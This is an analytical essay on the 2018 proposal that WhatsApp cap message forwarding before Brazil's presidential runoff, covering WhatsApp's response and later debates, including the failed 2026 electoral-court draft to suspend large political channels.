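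2. The app stores the list of fingerprints on every user's phone and updates it regularly.
3. When a user is about to send an image, the phone compares it with the list before encrypting it. If there is a match, the app can show a warning or refuse to send the image.
4. The recipient's phone makes the same comparison after decrypting the image, and can add a warning or block further forwarding.

WhatsApp would never see the image, though the researchers concede that new software on the phone creates more potential for security breaches.

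To estimate the benefit, they compared the date of each post of a debunked image with the date of the first fact-check. In Brazil 40.7% of the posts came after the fact-check, as did 82.2% in India. Blocking every match would therefore have prevented about 900 posts in Brazil. Benevenuto and Melo later stated that most messages in their groups had already been debunked when members shared them. That is hard to reconcile with the Brazilian data, because most posts came before the fact-check even among images that fact-checkers did debunk.

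A warning would prevent fewer posts than a block, because some people would ignore it. The 40.7% figure also depends on the phone recognising every copy, but a determined campaign could alter a picture until the fingerprint no longer matched.

Pictures used out of context are a harder problem, and they made up 16 of the 28 misleading images in the op-ed's count. If the false claim is written on the picture itself, the fingerprint may capture it. But if someone sends an authentic photograph with a false claim in the accompanying text, the fingerprint is the same as when a newspaper sends it with an accurate caption.

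## WhatsApp's refusal and the debate over who should act

The last step of the op-ed's argument was that WhatsApp could impose the limits within days without harming speech or privacy. The op-ed only paraphrased the company's reply that there was not enough time, and included no technical reason. Poynter (2018) asked WhatsApp for comment but had not heard back by publication.

### The precedent in India

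The authors replied that in India "it took only a few days for WhatsApp to start making adjustments", according to the op-ed's text in The Daily Tribune. Global Voices' *Lynch mobs in India, fake news in Brazil* reports that rumours on the app had helped set off lynchings that killed more than 20 people there in June and July 2018. India's Ministry of Electronics and IT reprimanded the company, which then lowered its limits on forwarding.

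Whether WhatsApp took days or weeks to respond in India depends on where the count starts. *Brazil's Experience a Red Flag for WhatsApp in Indian Polls, Say Experts* (Choudhary, 2018) reports that mobs had lynched at least 30 people since May, in at least some cases because of rumours forwarded by phone. WhatsApp introduced a label for forwarded messages in July and the five-chat limit later that month. The limit therefore came about two months after the first killings, but at most a few weeks after the label. The op-ed claimed only that WhatsApp had started within days. That may well be true counting from the reprimand, but with Brazil's runoff 11 days away, just starting would not have been enough.

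India is better evidence that the op-ed's first request was feasible. By October the five-chat limit had been in place there for about three months, so WhatsApp only had to extend an existing rule to Brazil. It is unclear how fast it could have done so. If the limit came with a new version of the app, Brazilians who put off updating would have kept the limit of 20 for a while. The other two requests had no precedent in India, where WhatsApp had not shortened broadcast lists or reduced the size of new groups.

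Global Voices writes that fact-checkers approached WhatsApp in early October, which would have given the company more than three weeks before the runoff. But the 17 October op-ed says its writers had contacted WhatsApp "this week", so the company had two weeks at most.

Pressure may explain the difference between India and Brazil better than engineering does. In India, people were dying and a ministry had publicly rebuked the company. In Brazil, the TSE made no such demand and, according to Global Voices, the country's internet law shielded platforms from liability for what users posted. But Brazil had some leverage. Its judges had suspended WhatsApp three times in 2015 and 2016, according to BuzzFeed News' *As Facebook Shows Off Its "Election War Room," A Massive WhatsApp Scandal*.

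### WhatsApp's wider case

Victoria Grand, WhatsApp's vice president for policy and communications, gave a different reason for leaving the forward limit at 20, saying the company was "pretty comfortable" with it. She spoke on a Tuesday, perhaps 16 October, the day before the op-ed appeared, so she wasn't responding to the published article. Still, if WhatsApp was comfortable with the limit, it would probably have kept it even with more time.

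The fullest defence was an article in Folha by Chris Daniels, the head of WhatsApp. Daniels wrote in the English version, *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil*, that over 90% of messages in the country were one-to-one and that most groups had about six members. He added that anyone who wanted to reach a million people would have to create over 4,000 groups.

The 90% figure counts messages sent, so it understates the reach of groups. Suppose that of 100 messages, 90 go to one person each and 10 go to groups of six. Each group message reaches five other people, so groups account for 50 of the 140 deliveries, or 36%. Larger groups would increase that share. Daniels also didn't say whether he counted broadcasts as one-to-one messages.

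Daniels's figure of 4,000 groups is roughly a million divided by 256. It is a reasonable answer to the fear that one person could address the whole country directly, though professionals might manage that many, since AM4 was already supplying 1,500 groups a day for Bolsonaro's campaign. More importantly, the op-ed was about messages that other people forward. In the earlier worked example with a limit of 20, three rounds of forwarding took a picture past a million memberships without anyone having to create a group. Daniels conceded that information "can go viral on WhatsApp even with these limits in place".

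He said little about the three requests themselves. He noted that some politicians wanted to raise the forwarding limit from 20 to 200 while others wanted to lower it, but he gave no reason for preferring 20 to five. He did not discuss shorter broadcast lists. He also did not respond directly to the request about new groups, though he pointed out that WhatsApp already limited group size and had made it harder to keep adding people back to groups they had left.

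Most of the article was about other measures. WhatsApp was removing hundreds of thousands of spam accounts and running an education campaign meant to reach 50 million Brazilians. It had also briefed 1,400 police officers, prosecutors and judicial officials on how to request the limited data it could provide. Some of this may have helped, especially against automated accounts, but none of it would have slowed an ordinary user who forwarded a false picture to 20 groups. Global Voices adds that the technical changes Daniels listed dated from July and applied worldwide. He also cited WhatsApp's work with Comprova, but it was less forthcoming with the fact-checkers at Aos Fatos, whose requests for a partnership it ignored, according to Noema's *Did WhatsApp help Bolsonaro win the Brazilian presidency?*

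### The revelations about mass messaging

Spam accounts became the main issue on 18 October, when Folha published its report on mass messaging. According to BuzzFeed News's summary of the report, marketing firms were sending messages against the left to phone numbers from Bolsonaro's own database of supporters and from lists sold by third parties. Some firms offered to sort the numbers by location and income. Contracts were worth up to 12 million reais ($3.2 million), although Brazilian law forbade companies to donate to campaigns.

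WhatsApp reacted within a day. On Friday it said it was banning accounts and sending cease-and-desist orders to the firms, according to a New York Times report quoted by Nieman Lab. Global Voices puts the number of banned accounts at over 100,000. The response shows that WhatsApp could act quickly during the campaign, but not whether it could have met the op-ed's requests. It already had the tools to ban accounts, while shorter lists and smaller groups would have required changes to the app.

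A year later WhatsApp admitted that a mass-messaging scheme had spread false news about Haddad on the app, according to Global Voices' *WhatsApp postpones Brazil launch of new Communities feature until after elections*. The admission supports the belief expressed in the op-ed that some of the distribution was organised.

Accounts differ on whether Daniels was responding to Folha. The internet-policy scholar Luca Belli wrote in The Conversation that the report compelled WhatsApp to publish an "apologetic" article, and Global Voices also places the article after the report. BuzzFeed News reported at the time that both appeared on the same Thursday, which leaves very little time for a reply. Daniels mentioned neither the report nor the marketing firms, but he did write that politicians had demanded a higher forward limit "last week", which fits a video that Bolsonaro posted on Saturday 13 October.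 He probably wrote the article before he knew what Folha was about to publish.

Patrícia Campos Mello, the Folha reporter who broke the story, received many threats, and someone hacked her WhatsApp account. The newspaper's own WhatsApp number received 220,000 messages in four days, which kept its staff from following up on what readers sent.

### The objection from free speech

In the video, Bolsonaro said that as president he would try to change WhatsApp's limit on how many people a user could message at once. He also wanted to make it harder for judges to suspend the app. His campaign relied heavily on WhatsApp, so he had an obvious interest in raising the limit, but the objection to lowering it doesn't depend on his motives.

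David Nemer had spent months in pro-Bolsonaro groups. In Quartz's *Fake news on WhatsApp swayed Brazil’s election. India should be worried*, he accepted that a five-chat limit could be a solution but thought it "not optimal", because it would restrict people's ability to communicate and might inhibit free expression. Under that limit, for example, a volunteer telling 15 neighbourhood groups about a lawful rally would have had to forward the message three times instead of once.

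The authors answered that the limits would end with the vote and would apply to every message, whatever it said. They also wrote that nothing in their proposals would "impede Brazilians' ability to communicate with friends and family". This is mostly true of private conversation, since few people need to send the same message to more than five chats at once. But it leaves out campaigning, which matters most in the last days before a vote. A rule that ignores content can also burden one side more than the other. Bolsonaro's voters were more likely than Haddad's to get political information on WhatsApp, so the limits would probably have affected them more.

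The op-ed's claim that the changes would not impinge on free expression was therefore too strong. The effect on expression does seem small, because everyone could still have said anything to anyone by taking a few more steps. But a determined propagandist could have taken the same steps, which weakens the op-ed's case for the changes.

The claim about privacy holds up better, since the caps did not depend on what a message contained. In the Columbia Journalism Review that August, Gupta and Taneja (2018) had argued that WhatsApp should use human moderators and its metadata, the records it keeps about messages it cannot read, to remove misinformation and punish bad actors. They thought this would work far better than slowing down all information. This more selective approach would have spared lawful campaigners, but it would also have required WhatsApp to examine who was spreading what, which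 the op-ed's limits avoided.

The Indian lawyer Rahul Matthan told Choudhary that the only way to stop such messages was to remove end-to-end encryption, which would reduce users' privacy. He may be right about stopping them altogether, but the op-ed asked only for a delay.

### Paid senders and data plans

Nemer suggested instead that WhatsApp ban and sue the marketing firms, and that Brazil build a faster judicial system to punish those who produced false news. These measures would have put the burden on the people who paid for and ran the mass messaging, without restricting ordinary users. Amba Kak of Mozilla, speaking to Choudhary, called for rules on the use of personal data in campaigns, because bulk senders depend on the sale of phone numbers.

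Prosecution is slow, and a conviction in 2019 would not have helped a voter who read a false message in October 2018. Nemer himself said that the TSE could not judge falsehoods as fast as people invented them, and that it could punish candidates only if they endorsed one in public. Prosecution and temporary limits address different parts of the problem, so Brazil could have used both.

Nemer also doubted that rules for one app would be useful for long. Misinformation had spread on blogs and the social network Orkut in 2010, mainly on Facebook in 2014 and on WhatsApp in 2018. He expected it to spread through a different technology in 2022. He was partly right, as Telegram, a rival messaging app, drew most of the attention that year, but by 2026 WhatsApp was again at the centre of an electoral dispute.

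Belli was more concerned with whether people could check a false message after it arrived, because zero-rated plans made it costly to look outside WhatsApp. Nearly three-quarters of Brazilian internet users had such plans in 2016. Cheaper data would not have slowed a rumour, and nobody could have arranged it in 11 days. But unlike the op-ed's limits, it would have left voters better informed after the election as well, though how much better is uncertain because many readers distrusted corrections.

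### What became of the op-ed

Outlets outside Brazil soon covered the op-ed, but they reported different parts of it. BuzzFeed News quoted the op-ed's figures on misleading images but left out its three requests. Nieman Lab reprinted the requests with WhatsApp's reply and the authors' answer. Global Voices covered both the figures and the requests, and wrote that many Brazilians might wonder why Facebook could not do for them what it had done for India. It also warned that it was almost impossible to measure whether the Indian limits had worked.

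Indian journalists were watching Brazil because their country would vote in 2019. In the Quartz interview, Nemer described the researchers' request and WhatsApp's refusal to Indian readers. Choudhary's article appeared in the Hindustan Times four days after the op-ed but doesn't cite it. The experts she interviewed worried about bulk messages and the sale of phone numbers, which suggests that Folha's report did more than the op-ed to make Brazil a warning for India.

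The academics Evangelista and Bruno cite the op-ed, along with two other works, to support the claim that WhatsApp played a crucial role in spreading misinformation in 2018. Citing it for that claim does not amount to endorsing the limits it proposed.

There is no evidence that the op-ed influenced WhatsApp. The worldwide limit of five chats came three months later and matched the op-ed's first request, but WhatsApp had begun testing that limit in India before the op-ed appeared. India was its largest market, with more than 200 million users and an election approaching. Dario Durigan, WhatsApp's head of public policy in Brazil, later said that "we learned a lot from 2018" and listed the cut from 20 to five among the improvements, according to The Markup, so the Brazilian election plausibly played some part. Folha's report and the lynchings in India put pressure on WhatsApp, and the op-ed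 may have added to it.

### The 2026 proposal to suspend large channels

In 2022 WhatsApp did hold back a feature, Communities, in Brazil until after the election. Bolsonaro, by then president, called the exception for Brazil "inadmissible" and met the company's executives on 27 April to press for an earlier launch, but they refused. The TSE denied having asked for the delay, and WhatsApp called it purely a business decision, according to Global Voices.

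Four years later, the pressure came from inside the court. President Lula faced Flávio Bolsonaro, Jair's son, in a runoff on 25 October 2026. WhatsApp had by then added channels, and one run by the congressman André Janones, Exército do Lula ("Lula's Army"), had reached 7 million followers. In 2018 Daniels had contrasted WhatsApp with apps that let people reach "millions at the push of a button". By his figures, reaching 7 million people would have taken more than 27,000 full groups.

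The TSE's vice-president, André Mendonça, drafted a rule that would have deactivated political channels with more than 200,000 followers from 48 hours before the runoff until 24 hours after it. Pontes (2026), in *TSE estuda desativar canais políticos no WhatsApp 48h antes da eleição*, reports that the rule would have extended the restrictions already in force for paid campaign posts to these channels. Bahia Notícias' *Kassio e Mendonça propõem proibir uso político de canais de WhatsApp* compares the rule to an existing ban on AI-generated content during the same hours.

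Mendonça's reasons were close to the op-ed's. His office said there was no time so close to the vote to reply to unlawful content or correct it. According to the draft, large channels also gave such content disproportionate reach. The criteria were impersonal and would apply to every candidate, but they would have hurt Lula's side more, since the main channel supporting Flávio Bolsonaro, Tropa do Flávio, had only 2 million followers.

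The court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, declined to put the draft to a vote. He said he opposed changing the rules on the eve of an election, and that the matter was not on the agenda of the only session left. Mendonça maintained that all the judges had agreed the subject needed addressing. But members of the court told Campos Mello, the reporter from 2018, that they had agreed only to block new channels, according to Bahia Notícias' *Mendonça diz que minuta bloqueando canais não foi iniciativa individual*. The op-ed had made the same distinction by exempting existing groups. *Proposta de Mendonça não vai adiante no TSE* (Maia, 2026) reported that the proposal had failed by the evening of 21 October.

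| | The op-ed's limits (2018) | Mendonça's draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act | WhatsApp, voluntarily | The TSE, through a binding rule |
| Who would be affected | All users in Brazil | Political channels with over 200,000 followers |
| Effect | Slower sharing | No channel at all for the period |
| Duration | Up to 11 days | From 48 hours before the vote to 24 hours after |
| Existing audiences | Existing groups exempt | Existing channels included |

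The draft was narrower and would have left private conversations alone. Judges can see what a channel posts because anyone can follow it, but they cannot see what is posted in a family group. The draft was still the more serious restriction on political speech, even though it would have affected far fewer people, because it would have completely silenced a few large political voices, including their lawful posts. The op-ed's limits would only have slowed everyone's sharing slightly. The draft would also have left untouched the private forwarding that those limits were meant to reduce.

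A court order has the clear advantage that people can contest it. In 2018 WhatsApp could reject the op-ed's request in a sentence, and its writers could appeal only through a newspaper. The 2026 dispute was messier but more open to challenge. Earlier in October, Nunes Marques had suspended Exército do Lula at the request of Flávio Bolsonaro's campaign, which accused it of spreading disinformation. Another judge restored it, finding no grounds for the suspension. Nunes Marques suspended it again because it wasn't registered as a campaign channel, then lifted the suspension once Lula's campaign had registered it.

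On 22 October he gave Meta, Google and X 24 hours to supply information about allegedly coordinated activity from the channel, according to Meio News' *TSE nega ter determinado suspensão de canais do WhatsApp* (2026). *Ministro do TSE impede suspensão de canal ‘Exército do Lula’ sem decisão* (Gullino, 2026) reported that Lula's campaign obtained a ruling the next day that nobody could suspend the channel without a full-court decision. The judge, Floriano de Azevedo Marques, cited a risk of abuse of power, according to *Ministro do TSE barra tentativa de Nunes Marques de suspender canal* (Prado, 2026).
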